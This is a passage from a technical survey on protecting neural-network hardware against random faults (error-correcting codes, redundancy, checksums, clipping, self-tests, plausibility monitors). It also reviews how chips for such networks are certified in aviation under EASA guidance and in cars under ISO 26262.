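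A developer can't rely on the next frames to correct an error. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that faults in a graphics processor made a driving system misclassify objects for up to eight frames in a row, or about a second, since new sensor data arrived 7.5 times a second. However, none of these misclassifications changed the commands to the car.

### Error-correcting memory

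An error-correcting code stores check bits with each word of data. Each check bit records whether a particular set of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the chip reads the word, it recalculates the check bits, and the pattern of mismatches identifies the wrong bit. The usual codes correct one wrong bit per word and detect two. For a 32-bit word this takes seven check bits, or 22% more memory. Many systems also scrub the whole memory at intervals, reading each word and correcting any error, so that two separate upsets rarely accumulate in the same word.

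The error-correcting code does not protect the arithmetic and, as in the older beam tests, often replaces silent errors with crashes. Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, measured this effect on an Nvidia Ampere processor in a neutron beam. With error correction on, an unprotected image classifier produced 58% fewer harmless silent errors but 3.1 times as many crashes. About 73% of these crashes came from the code's alarm for two wrong bits. A safety engineer can treat them as detected faults if the vehicle can manage without the network while the network restarts.

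*SANAI* (2026) avoids the extra memory by storing the check information in the weights, which changes their values slightly. A test on 1,000 images showed no loss of accuracy. The version that detects faults caught every flip in the second-highest bit of an 8-bit weight and half the flips in the bit below it. It caught fewer than about a fifth of the flips in the top bit, where a flip changes the weight most. A separate version that corrects faults repaired up to two flips per block in all 10,000 random blocks of weights tested at each fault level.

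### Duplicated and triplicated computation

If two circuits do the same calculation and their results differ, at least one of them is faulty, but the comparison does not show which. The system can then repeat the calculation or stop. With three circuits, it can take a majority vote and continue. Both methods catch transient and permanent faults in the copied circuits, whatever form the error takes.

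Full duplication needs about twice the circuitry, or about twice the time if the same circuit does everything twice. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) reports that duplication in one accelerator had a performance overhead of 20% to 132%, depending on the configuration. Checks designed for that accelerator had an average overhead of 3.55% and detected more than 98% of the errors.

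Developers can also triplicate a program in software, but the copies then share much of the hardware. In *GPU Reliability Assessment*, Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) triplicated general-purpose programs on a simulated graphics processor. The programs took about three times as long to run, and some silent errors remained. For example, a fault can corrupt a result in a cache after the program has last read it, and the processor then writes the wrong value to memory without another check. Triplication also uses three times as much memory, which gives faults more opportunities to cause a crash, and some programs ended up more vulnerable than before.

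### Safe-NEureka

*Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) describes an accelerator for satellites that can switch between a fast mode and a redundant mode, so it doesn't have to duplicate every calculation. Its 16 processing elements are divided into two halves. In the fast mode, each half works on a different part of the image. In the redundant mode, both halves do the same calculation, one of them a clock cycle later, so that a brief disturbance is less likely to cause the same error in both. If the results differ, the accelerator discards them and recalculates that part of the layer.

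In both modes, error-correcting codes protect the data on the way to and from memory, and three copies of the controller vote on its signals. Triplication made the controller 3.4 times as large, but the controller takes up only about a tenth of the accelerator. The researchers measured time and energy for one convolutional layer, and injected 100,000 faults per test into a gate-level model running smaller layers:

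| | Unprotected original | Fast mode | Redundant mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area | 0.235 mm² | 0.271 mm² | 0.271 mm² |
| Time for the layer | 20.4 µs | 21.4 µs | 38.9 µs |
| Energy for the layer | 4.45 µJ | 5.0 µJ | 9.4 µJ |
| Injected faults that gave a wrong result | 6.5–7.6% | not reported | 0.20–0.25% |

The protected design is only 15% larger because it reuses existing processing elements. By comparison, Tedeschi and colleagues list a triplicated accelerator that needs about three times as much time and energy in its fault-tolerant mode. Aphelios, another design, duplicates only its control logic and the most important calculations. It needs 31% more area, 33% more energy and 11% more time.

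Redundancy removed about 96% of the harmful faults, but most injected faults had no effect even in the unprotected design. If all fault sites were equally likely to fail, redundancy would reduce the rate of harmful faults from about 70 FIT to just over 2 FIT in logic with a raw fault rate of 1,000 FIT. The remaining wrong results came from faults in the voting circuits and the error-correcting code logic.

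Recalculation takes between 0.2 and 5 microseconds for layers with up to 256 input channels, which is negligible compared with the time between two camera frames. It works only for transient faults, the only kind the researchers injected. A permanent fault would probably make the halves disagree at every attempt, so the system would need a limit on retries. Both halves receive the same weights, so if a weight is wrong before it reaches them, their results agree and only the error-correcting code can catch the fault.

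### Identical and different networks

Two copies of the same network on identical hardware should give exactly the same output for the same image, so the comparison needs no tolerance that might let a small error through. But because the copies have the same weights, they also share every functional insufficiency, such as a failure to recognise people in wheelchairs.

Two differently trained networks may make different mistakes, so one can sometimes catch what the other misses. But they also disagree when the hardware is working correctly. If each gives the right answer on 95% of images and their errors are independent, exactly one of them is wrong on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of images. At 30 frames per second, that is almost three disagreements a second, while a hardware fault might occur once in many years. The developer would have to ignore small or brief disagreements, and would then also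 miss hardware faults that cause similar ones.

If the networks make many of the same errors, they disagree less often but also protect less against gaps in their training. Networks trained on the same images are likely to share such gaps. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) consider it an open question whether anyone can build sufficiently different channels of comparable quality. They warn that the weakest channel often determines how the whole system behaves.

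DeepDyve, a variant that needs less computation, uses a smaller network to check the main one. According to *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), the main network repeats its calculation whenever the two disagree. A transient error in an activation will have disappeared by then, but a flipped weight will produce the same wrong answer again, so the system can't distinguish it from an ordinary disagreement.

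### Checksums on matrix products

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of matrix multiplications, which can be checked without repeating them. For example, multiplying a matrix of activations with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a matrix of weights with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives a matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A flipped bit could turn the 50 (binary 110010) into 58 (111010).

To predict the column sums of the product, the chip adds up the columns of the activation matrix, which gives (4, 6), and multiplies this row by the weights: 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. To predict the row sums, it adds up the rows of the weight matrix, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies the activations by them: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. It then compares these predictions with the sums of the actual result:

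| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual row sum | Expected row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | **58** | 101 | **93** |
| Actual column sum | 62 | 80 | | |
| Expected column sum | 62 | **72** | | |

The sums of row 2 and column 2 are both too high by 8, so the wrong entry is where that row and column cross, and subtracting 8 corrects it. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes a variant that needs only row checks. It adds a second sum, with each entry multiplied by its column number. For row 2 this sum is 43 + 2 × 58 = 159 instead of 143. Dividing this difference of 16 by the first difference of 8 gives the column number, 2.

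Correction assumes at most one error per row. If a particle corrupts a whole block of values, the checksums will usually detect the error but cannot correct it reliably. The checksums also miss some wrong weights. If the 8 in the weight matrix turned into a 9 before the multiplication, the column check would use the wrong weight too, so it would pass. The row check would find the error if the chip had stored the sums 11 and 15 in advance. With floating-point numbers, rounding causes small differences even on healthy hardware, so the check needs a threshold, and errors below it go unnoticed. Integer arithmetic avoids this problem as long as the totals don't overflow.

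In theory, the method adds little computation for large matrices. The column check takes half as many multiplications as the product itself when the activation matrix has two rows, but only a thousandth as many when it has 1,000. In practice, it can add substantial running time on a graphics processor. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues list two software versions tested in neutron beams. One covered 60% of the errors that changed the network's answer and took 57% more time, and the other covered 87.5% and took 23% more time.

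Dedicated circuits add less overhead. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) describes a circuit that checks a transformer's whole attention layer with a single checksum. Ordinary checksums cannot do this because the layer multiplies three matrices with a non-linear step in between. The circuit adds 5.3% to the area and less than 1.9% to the energy use.

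Another way to save time is to check only the layers where errors do the most harm, as *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) proposes for language models. It defines coverage as the share of the accuracy loss that the checks prevent. Diagnostic coverage in ISO 26262 is instead a share of the fault rate, so an engineer could not enter the paper's figure in an FMEDA.

### Clipping values to their normal range

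A flipped exponent bit can produce a value far larger than any that occurs on fault-free hardware. Ranger, a widely studied technique, records the largest output of each activation layer on part of the training data and later reduces any larger output to that maximum. The reduced value is usually still wrong, but the network can often tolerate an error of that size.

The benefit of protection depends on the network. *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs* (2025) tested Ranger and Adaptive Clipper, which combines clipping with retraining, by flipping single bits in 32-bit floating-point weights. In the small network LeNet-5, 3.31% of the flips changed answers without protection, compared with 0.97% with Ranger and 0.85% with Adaptive Clipper. In MobileNetV2, Ranger lowered the share by only 0.01 percentage points and Adaptive Clipper by 0.20, because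 the network's activation functions already cut off everything above 6. The estimated increase in inference time is up to 7.5% for Ranger and up to 3.5% for Adaptive Clipper.

Clipping also adds little to networks that use 8-bit integers, because the chip already limits each layer's output to what 8 bits can hold. It is therefore much less useful for many car accelerators than the results for floating-point networks suggest. Clipping doesn't raise an alarm unless the developer adds one, so a permanent fault whose effects it hides may remain latent.

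### Training for fault tolerance

DieHardNet, developed by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, is a version of the image classifier ResNet44 with four changes. Its activation functions cap their output at 6. They come directly after the convolutions, so they clip an error before the normalisation step can spread it. A filter removes undefined values ("not a number"), which clipping does not catch. The fourth change is fault-aware training, in which the researchers corrupted the output of a random layer for three quarters of the training images. This training made the network more reliable when it used whole blocks of wrong values, but not when it used single wrong values.

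The measured improvement depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Reduction in errors that change the answer |
|---|---|
| Faults injected into instructions, 10 image classes | 106 times fewer |
| Faults injected into instructions, 100 image classes | 6 times fewer |
| Neutron beam, older Pascal processor | 3.5 times fewer |
| Neutron beam, Ampere processor with error correction | 2.7 times fewer |
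| Neutron beam, Ampere processor without error correction | 1.2 times fewer |

The beam results are a better guide to DieHardNet's performance in use because neutrons can strike any part of the processor, whereas the injected faults affected only the results of floating-point instructions. The paper also reports a "coverage" of 93.22% for DieHardNet, but this figure compares its harmful errors with its own harmless ones. DieHardNet had about 63% fewer harmful errors than the ordinary network on the same processor.

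DieHardNet doesn't slow down inference, but its accuracy without hardware faults was 91.31%, compared with 92.23% for the ordinary network, or about nine more mistakes per 1,000 images. The difference may be chance variation between training runs. If it is real, it would far outweigh the benefit in a car, where hardware faults affect only a tiny fraction of images.

### Self-tests for permanent faults

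A self-test feeds known inputs to a circuit and compares the outputs with stored answers. Peltekis, Nicopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays*, use the weights already in the accelerator as part of the test. Their array runs networks in which at least half the weights are zero, and it tests itself every time it loads a new group of weights.

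In the first of four tests, every input is 1, so each column of the array adds up its weights. If the weights in a column are 3, −1 and 4, the total should be 6. The array then adds a stored value of −6, and a nonzero result indicates a fault. The second test uses inputs of −1 to produce the opposite bit pattern, which reveals bits stuck at the other value. The other two tests check whether the array matches each weight with the right input and passes the inputs correctly from column to column.

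The tests add 0.5% to 2% to the running time and 3% to the array's area. In a gate-level simulation of an 8×8 array, they detected 88.7% of the stuck-at faults after the first layer of ResNet50 and 94.2% after all the layers, because each new group of weights exercises different circuits. Most of the undetected faults were inside the multipliers. Peltekis and colleagues argue that if a group of weights passes the test, the array will almost certainly calculate correctly with that group. This is doubtful, since a product also depends on the activation, and the tests use only the activation values −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

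Self-tests designed to exercise the whole circuit can find more faults. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024) reports, based on earlier work, that they detect 100% of stuck-at faults. Once a test has located a permanent fault, some designs bypass the faulty element and redo its share of the computation on a spare one.

### Plausibility checks across frames and sensors

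Plausibility checks examine the network's output instead of the hardware. Buerkle and colleagues at Intel developed a monitor with two parts. The first checks whether each object's movement between frames is physically possible, so a pedestrian who appears to jump two metres sideways within a tenth of a second would raise an alarm. The second checks whether the laser scanner (lidar) also detects something at the reported position.

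They tested the monitor in a driving simulator by altering the positions and speeds in a correct list of objects. The table shows the approximate size above which each check detected most errors:

| Error | Check on movement | Check against lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong position, transient | 0.4 m | 0.7 m |
| Wrong position, permanent | not detected | 0.7 m |
| Wrong speed, transient | 2 m/s | not detected |
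| Wrong speed, permanent | 6 m/s | not detected |

The researchers regard position errors of about 1 metre and speed errors of about 3 metres per second as dangerous, so the monitor is sensitive enough except for permanent speed errors. The movement check cannot detect a permanent position error because an object that is always two metres too far to the left still moves plausibly. A permanent hardware fault can also make the network miss an object in one image after another, which *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) examines for the object detector YOLOv3. If the object never appears in the list, there is no movement to check. The lidar can still detect the object unless something blocks its view.

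The lidar check took 18 milliseconds on average and the movement check 13 on a small processor of a type that could meet automotive safety requirements. Sensor data arrive every 50 to 100 milliseconds. The movement check may need two updates, so it can detect an error within about 0.2 seconds.

These checks can also catch some functional insufficiencies, because they look for implausible answers whatever the cause. But the simulator results don't give a diagnostic coverage for hardware faults, because the researchers chose the errors themselves and didn't measure what share of bit flips would produce position errors of more than 0.7 metres.

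### Rankings that depend on the injection level

Researchers usually test software measures with application-level injection, which introduces faults in software. In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening Strategies*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) examined whether this method affects which measure looks best. They compared Ranger, Adaptive Clipper and Swap ReLU6, which limits activations to 6 and changes the order of layers as in DieHardNet. For the instruction-level tests, they simulated stuck bits in the registers and arithmetic units of an Nvidia graphics processor and counted how often each one produced a wrong value. They then flipped bits at similar rates in the application-level tests.

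For ResNet18, at the higher of two error rates, the accuracy was:

| | Flipped bits in weights (application level) | Stuck bits in arithmetic units (instruction level) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| Adaptive Clipper | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| No protection | 30.7% | 67.3% |
| Swap ReLU6 | 30.6% | 71.7% |

The two columns have opposite orders. A developer who relied on the application-level test would choose Ranger, but when the arithmetic units were faulty, the network performed much worse with Ranger than with no protection. Application-level injection also produced no crashes, whereas up to 47.5% of the register faults crashed MobileNetV2.

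At the lower error rate, Ranger came first in both tests, so the ranking did not reverse. The MobileNetV2 results are hard to use because the paper's discussion and conclusion contradict each other on which measure came first. The fault-free accuracies listed for two of the network's hardened versions also differ between the two levels, and the instruction-level values are identical to those for ResNet18, which suggests a copying error.

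No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison with permanent faults in neural networks. The 2025 comparison of hardening techniques comes from the same department in Turin and used two application-level error models. It found that the techniques' ranking depends on the network and the error model. *Effective Fault Effects Evaluation for Permanent Faults in GPUs executing DNNs* also found that faults injected closer to the hardware can reduce accuracy more than changes to a network's parameters, but Guerrero Balaguera, who wrote it, is a co-author of the 2024 study.

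The closest independent evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who studied transient faults in 11 general-purpose programs, comparing instruction-level injection with a simulation of the processor's internal memories. The two methods gave opposite results about which program was more vulnerable for 23 of the 55 possible pairs (42%). Triplication also appeared to eliminate silent errors under instruction-level injection, but the more detailed simulation showed that some remained. Instruction-level injection, which Esposito and colleagues use as the more realistic method, can therefore be misleading too.

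Published coverage figures are comparable only if they come from the same kind of fault at the same level. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues compare DieHardNet with other measures in a table that lists a coverage of 98.96% for Ranger and 60% for one of the checksum methods. Ranger's figure comes from simulated single-bit flips, many of which produce the very large values that Ranger removes. The checksum figure comes from a neutron beam that also hit circuits outside the matrix multiplication, so the two figures do not show which measure would protect a given accelerator better.

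## Case reports of qualifying neural-network hardware

Before a neural network enters service in a car or aircraft, its developer must convince a safety assessor or an aviation authority that the chip it runs on is suitable. Few developers have publicly described how they approached this. In the most detailed account, Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based systems for aircraft, explains why it decided against graphics processors.

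### Daedalean's project with EASA

Daedalean and EASA studied together how to assure neural networks in aircraft from July 2020 to May 2021. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe the results in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, using the example of a system that detects other aircraft in camera images. They estimate that an object detector processing six 12-megapixel images a second can need roughly 10 trillion operations per second and 100 million parameters, the same number of weights assumed in the earlier radiation estimate. Daedalean's products needed 2 to 5 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each camera.

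Some CPUs come with evidence for AMC 20-152A, the guidance on airborne hardware, but they were too slow to run the neural network. They can handle the steps after the network, such as tracking an object from frame to frame. Graphics processors are fast enough, but Daedalean objects to them for reasons given in Appendix B of the report.

EASA at first left this appendix out for confidentiality reasons. It added the appendix in January 2024, after Daedalean had made it public, according to EASA's project web page, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024). The analysis dates from 2021, so it does not cover newer chips. Daedalean, an applicant, wrote it to explain why it favoured FPGAs, so the company was defending its own product choice. EASA staff co-wrote the main report, but a disclaimer states that nothing in that report creates expectations about future certification.

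### Graphics processors under AMC 20-152A

Daedalean went through five of EASA's objectives for finished commercial chips (COTS devices):

| Objective | What EASA expects of the applicant | Daedalean's objection |
|---|---|---|
| COTS-2 | Access to manuals, lists of known errors and notices of changes; at DAL A and B, also a check that the chip is mature | Makers keep much of this secret and replace their designs every few years |
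| COTS-3 | Evidence of reliability if the chip runs outside its maker's limits | Timing varies in ways that the user cannot predict |
| COTS-4 | A way to show compliance for microcode that the maker has not qualified | One chip needs about 650 KB of undisclosed microcode |
| COTS-5 | An assessment of the chip's known errors (errata) | Makers rarely publish them for high-end graphics processors |
| COTS-7 | Verification of the chip in its intended use, including its interface with software; at DAL A and B, also evidence that unused functions do no harm | No maker of a sufficiently powerful chip would disclose enough about the interface |

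Chip makers usually provided installation manuals under confidentiality agreements, but not the equivalent of a full user manual. Daedalean reverse-engineered an open-source driver (the software that operates the chip) and partly adapted it, but could not finish because the maker withheld necessary information even after Daedalean had signed all the agreements. Daedalean suspects that makers leave some functions undocumented to avoid patent lawsuits. It also sees little commercial reason for them to change, because aviation buys so few chips.

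Microcode is low-level software that controls a chip's internal units. The 650 KB of microcode in AMD's Polaris 11 runs the power management and the schedulers that distribute work, among other things. If the power management lowers the clock speed when the chip gets hot, the network's answer may arrive late. An engineer who can't inspect the microcode can measure this delay in tests, but can't be sure of having found the worst case.

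Larger chips are more likely to contain manufacturing defects. Makers can switch off the defective region of a chip and still sell it. Data then have to travel around that region, so two chips sold as the same product may take different times to do the same work. If the network must answer within 100 milliseconds, a 95-millisecond result on one chip doesn't prove that another will be fast enough.

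Daedalean also objects that advanced chips may detect small failures internally and repeat the operation or assign it to another unit. Safe-NEureka, the satellite accelerator described earlier, also repeats calculations, but its designers published how long the repeats take. Retrying is useful protection if the developer can include the delay in the timing analysis, which is hard when the maker does not document it.

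Some of these objections depend on how the applicant uses the chip. COTS-3 applies only outside the maker's limits, so an applicant with good cooling and heating might avoid it, although the chip's timing could still vary within those limits. The conditions on maturity and unused functions apply only at DAL A and B, whereas the current drafts for machine learning go no higher than DAL C. At DAL C, the remaining objection is the lack of information about known errors, microcode and the software interface. This is also the objection that Daedalean supports with its own experience.

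### Thousands of cores under AMC 20-193

AMC 20-193 is EASA's guidance on multi-core processors, whose cores can delay one another because they share resources such as memory. Daedalean used the proposed text because EASA had not yet published the final version. Daedalean acknowledged that graphics processors may not strictly fall under this guidance, but considered some of its objectives relevant.

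The proposed text assumed that the developer assigns each program to a core at start-up and leaves it there. A graphics processor has thousands of small cores, and its scheduler continuously distributes work among them. An image has far more pixels than the chip has cores, so assigning every calculation to a fixed core would be neither feasible nor desirable.

Daedalean itself suggests getting around this by timing the kernels, the small programs that the cores run. All the cores working on a layer run the same kernel on different pieces of data, and a network needs only a few different kernels. A developer could therefore measure each kernel's running time systematically and build a good timing model, provided the kernels stay few and simple. EASA's proposed text allowed dynamic assignment if the applicant could show that proven restrictions made the behaviour predictable.

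A further complication is that neural-network software often generates many versions of a kernel, runs them all on the chip and keeps the fastest, because its programmers do not know the details of the hardware. A developer could make this choice once, before certification, and then freeze it. The generated code would then work only with one hardware configuration and a limited set of data layouts, and people probably could not review it.

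Graphics processors can also take control of the connection to main memory and delay the CPU's access to it. Daedalean doubted that manufacturers would disclose enough to limit these delays in software, so the aircraft might need additional hardware outside the graphics processor. This makes secrecy a bigger obstacle than the number of cores. Daedalean concluded that meeting the guidance was "not infeasible" but hard.

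### Random faults in Daedalean's comparison

The appendix mainly covers design information and timing. It mentions silicon defects only as a reason for unpredictable timing. Daedalean did not discuss the two objectives most relevant to random hardware faults: COTS-6, under which applicants report a chip's failure modes for the safety assessment, and COTS-8, which covers inadvertent changes to critical settings.

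Daedalean could not obtain documentation for the schedulers, which were among the main sources of crashes in the beam tests by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues. Without that documentation, an engineer also can't trace which random faults would stop or delay the network's output.

With an FPGA, the developer can write the accelerator's circuits or buy them in a readable hardware description language. Cima and colleagues expect such an accelerator to have its own small instruction set, so that it can run different networks. A compiler then translates the trained network into these instructions. Storing the instructions takes memory, but the circuits can be smaller and simpler, which reduces the risk of failures. However, the developer has to verify both the circuits and the instruction set. Buyers can't inspect some commercial circuit designs for FPGAs, and these designs raise much the same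 difficulties as a finished chip.

A readable design also allows fault injection at register-transfer level. But Daedalean's list of reasons doesn't mention that particle strikes can also corrupt an FPGA's configuration memory. For the FPGA that Agiakatsikas and colleagues tested, their estimates work out to one upset in its memories every 1.8 months of continuous operation at cruise altitude. Scrubbing limits the damage, and many upsets have no effect. A fair comparison would still need measured failure rates for both kinds of chip running the same network, which the appendix does not contain.

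Intel and Daedalean published a white paper on building machine learning into avionics, according to Mobility Engineering's *The Future of Avionics*. The paper is weak support for choosing FPGAs because the two companies shared a commercial interest, and Intel sold FPGAs as well as processors. Researchers in Munich and at NASA make a more direct counterargument, but it covers only functions whose failure would have minor consequences.

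### Runway signs at DAL D

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, argue that developers can already certify a neural network at DAL D under the existing standards, because the standards require much less at that level. For example, developers do not have to trace low-level requirements, so it does not matter that nobody can write a requirement for a single weight.

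The researchers distinguish three hardware cases. If the network runs as software on an ordinary processor, the software standard DO-178C covers it, and machine learning adds no special hardware considerations. If the developer builds the network into an FPGA or a dedicated chip, DO-254 applies, but the objectives that cause problems for neural networks do not apply at DAL D. If the network runs on a graphics processor, DO-254 has no specific objectives, and the EASA guidance that the researchers used covered only cockpit displays. Because that guidance added nothing for graphics processors at DAL D, they conclude that developers can treat these chips like ordinary processors. However, they warn that the many cores still make certification difficult.

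This is compatible with Daedalean's analysis, because AMC 20-152A applies the objectives that Daedalean considered so hard to meet to DAL A to C but not to DAL D. The chip is no better documented and fails no less often at DAL D, but the authority requires less evidence. Developers also don't have to calculate whether they meet the limit for minor failure conditions. A network could therefore be approved at this level without any evidence about flipped bits.

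The same three researchers applied their approach to a hypothetical system in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. It uses YOLOv2, an object detector, to find airport signs in camera images while an aircraft taxis. The network is the same in three variants:

| Variant | What it does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot aid | Reads signs aloud to the pilot | DAL D |
| Safety monitor | Warns the pilot and brakes if the aircraft passes a "do not enter" sign | DAL C |
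| Autonomous taxiing | Passes the signs to the computer that steers the aircraft | DAL B or A |

Dmitriev and colleagues worked through the DAL D objectives for software. The network had to achieve an average precision above 95% and exceeded 99% in tests on synthetic and real images. They ran these tests on a PC and left out tests with a physical camera and embedded hardware because, they argued, these would not differ significantly from those for conventional software.

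This is reasonable for checking that a program loads and runs on the aircraft's computer. It is less convincing for hardware faults, whose effects depend on the number format, the memory layout and the network. The test set was also small, with about 150 synthetic images in the normal range and 50 real ones. If each showed one sign, the margin of error for a precision of 95% would be about three percentage points, which is too wide to tell whether a fault had reduced the network's precision below the requirement.

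The study also does not address when the network's memory is exposed to radiation. The system works only on the ground, where neutrons are far scarcer than at cruise altitude. But if the weights stay in memory during the flight, a bit flipped in the air will still be wrong when the aircraft taxis to the gate. Reloading the weights after landing would easily correct such errors.

### ADIMA on an existing avionics computer

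ADIMA, an experimental system from the University of Stuttgart, uses no special hardware. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) use it to identify the lights connected to an aircraft's computers. The system applies a series of currents to each light, measures the voltages and passes the resulting curve to two small networks. The first checks whether the curve looks like that of a known light, and the second determines the light's colour. The same approach serves cabin lighting at DAL D and emergency lighting at DAL A.

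The networks run on a dated single-core PowerPC processor, in a section of memory limited to one megabyte, so the researchers chose network sizes that would fit. They tested the networks on the target hardware, which the runway-sign study did not do, and all the tests of the integrated system passed. The hardware includes two different types of computer module, which reduces the risk that one design error disables all the emergency lights.

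Luettig and colleagues also carried out a safety assessment, which shows how two analyses can both miss a hardware fault. They list three failures, in which the system detects nothing, identifies a device wrongly or sends erratic commands. They attribute only the erratic commands to the avionics hardware and leave them to the hardware's own safety assessment. They attribute wrong identification to software errors and to failures or changes in the connected devices. But a flipped bit in a weight could also make the network mistake another device for a light. The researchers rate that mistake as potentially catastrophic because it could start a fire.

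The risk is probably small, because the networks identify the devices only when the computer starts. Suppose this takes one minute on the ground and the whole megabyte is sensitive, with the illustrative cross-section of 10⁻¹⁵ cm² per bit used earlier. The chance of an upset is then

8,000,000 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 13 × 1/60 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁹

per start. Spread over a two-hour flight, that is about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, just below the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, even without masking or error correction. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would still apply. A network that watches for other aircraft throughout the flight has far more weights and is exposed for much longer, so ADIMA's favourable position does not carry over to it.

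For networks that need an accelerator, Luettig and colleagues describe two other arrangements. Developers can put the accelerator inside the avionics computer, but they then have to recertify that computer at the highest level required by any function it runs, typically DAL A. Or they can put the accelerator in a separate box, connected by a data bus, which only has to meet the level of its own function. The avionics computer can then limit the damage from a faulty accelerator by rejecting late or impossible values, but catching a plausible wrong answer would need a separate check.

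The researchers worked through EASA's draft objectives for machine learning without an authority's approval, and they did not cover all of them. For the DAL A version, they identified open problems, such as the lack of a measure for how much test data is enough.

### PilotEye and the first approvals

PilotEye has made the most visible progress towards certification of any civil project. It uses Daedalean's neural networks to detect birds, gliders, drones and aircraft that do not transmit their position, and to alert the pilots of light aircraft. According to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*, a text by Daedalean, Daedalean's partner Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft type. EASA was to validate the approval in parallel. Daedalean's timeline shows that in April 2022 the FAA issued an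 issue paper and EASA a certification review item.

Certification has taken longer than planned. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that Daedalean expected it by early 2025. At the Paris Airshow in June 2025, Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Scerri that the company had developed a certification method with both authorities. Later that year, *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, reported that the project had passed two of four audits and that the third had been due to begin that summer. The authorities usually audit the plans first, then development, verification and the final product, so passing two audits is little evidence of test results on the aircraft's hardware.

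AOPA also states that no safety-critical AI had been certified for civil aviation at that time. The article does not give PilotEye's DAL or name the chip it uses.

No prominent reports of an approval seem to have appeared since then, although an approval may have gone unnoticed. In *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (September 2026), Siff counted more than a dozen companies working on AI-related cockpit products, including PilotEye. Some of the products for light aircraft were already on sale, but that does not mean an authority had certified an airborne network, because Siff's examples include a system for analysing maintenance records. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026), Ryan reported that EASA was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

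### Two ASILs for one driving chip

Carmakers sell vehicles whose driving computers run neural networks, and chip makers advertise these computers with ASIL ratings. A rating can describe how rigorously the maker specified, designed and tested the chip (the ASIL for systematic faults) or whether the chip meets the hardware metrics, such as SPFM and PMHF (the ASIL for random faults).

A chip can have different ASIL ratings for systematic and random faults. In 2020, Nvidia announced that the assessor TÜV SÜD had rated Xavier, an older driving chip that includes a graphics processor, at ASIL D for systematic faults but ASIL C for random ones. The limit on the rate of dangerous random hardware failures (PMHF) is ten times stricter at ASIL D than at ASIL C, so a buyer who read only "ASIL D" could expect far fewer of these failures than the assessment supports.

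Using two chips does not automatically remove this difference. ISO 26262 lets developers split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements and develop each to a lower ASIL. But the targets for random faults still apply to the whole safety goal, so the developer has to show that the two chips together meet the ASIL D figures.

A rating may also cover only part of a chip. The coverage figures from Cha and colleagues apply only to the chip's safety island, so they are not evidence about the unit that runs the network.

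### What the certificate leaves to the carmaker

A chip maker normally has its product assessed as a safety element out of context. The carmaker then has to check the assumptions behind the assessment and add what the chip maker could not know:

| Question | What the chip maker can establish | What the carmaker still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| How often do faults occur? | A rate for assumed temperatures and operating hours | Whether the car stays within these assumptions |
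| Which faults does the chip detect? | The coverage of its built-in mechanisms | Whether the car's software switches them on and responds to their alarms |
| How quickly does the system react? | The time from fault to alarm | The time from alarm to a safe state |
| What do undetected faults do? | Whether they cause wrong, late or missing results | Whether this network then misses a pedestrian |

Suppose an accelerator has a raw fault rate of 1,000 FIT and its safety mechanisms control 98% of it. The remaining 20 FIT are well within the limit for ASIL C, and the SPFM of 98% also meets the ASIL C target. A carmaker wants to use the chip for emergency braking at ASIL D and can allow it only 3 FIT, so the carmaker has to deal with the other 17. It could, for instance, add checks outside the chip or show that its network tolerates 85% of the faults that the mechanisms miss.

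Before claiming this tolerance, the carmaker needs to know how the chip maker calculated the 20 FIT. If the chip maker counted every undetected fault as dangerous, the figure holds for any network, and the carmaker can try to reduce it with evidence from its own network. If the chip maker had already classed some faults as safe because a sample network tolerated them, the carmaker would count the same masking twice. The true rate could also exceed 20 FIT if the carmaker's network is less tolerant than the sample. A certificate that states only the ASIL does not show how the faults were classed, so the carmaker needs the FMEDA and its assumptions.

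### What each industry publishes

In aviation, there is a detailed public list of objections to one kind of chip, but apparently no approved airborne neural network whose hardware evidence outsiders can study. In the car industry, neural-network chips are already on the road. Their makers announce assessment results but usually share the safety manual and the FMEDA only with customers, under confidentiality agreements. Outsiders can therefore learn that an assessor accepted a chip, but usually not how many of its faults the maker classed as safe or why.

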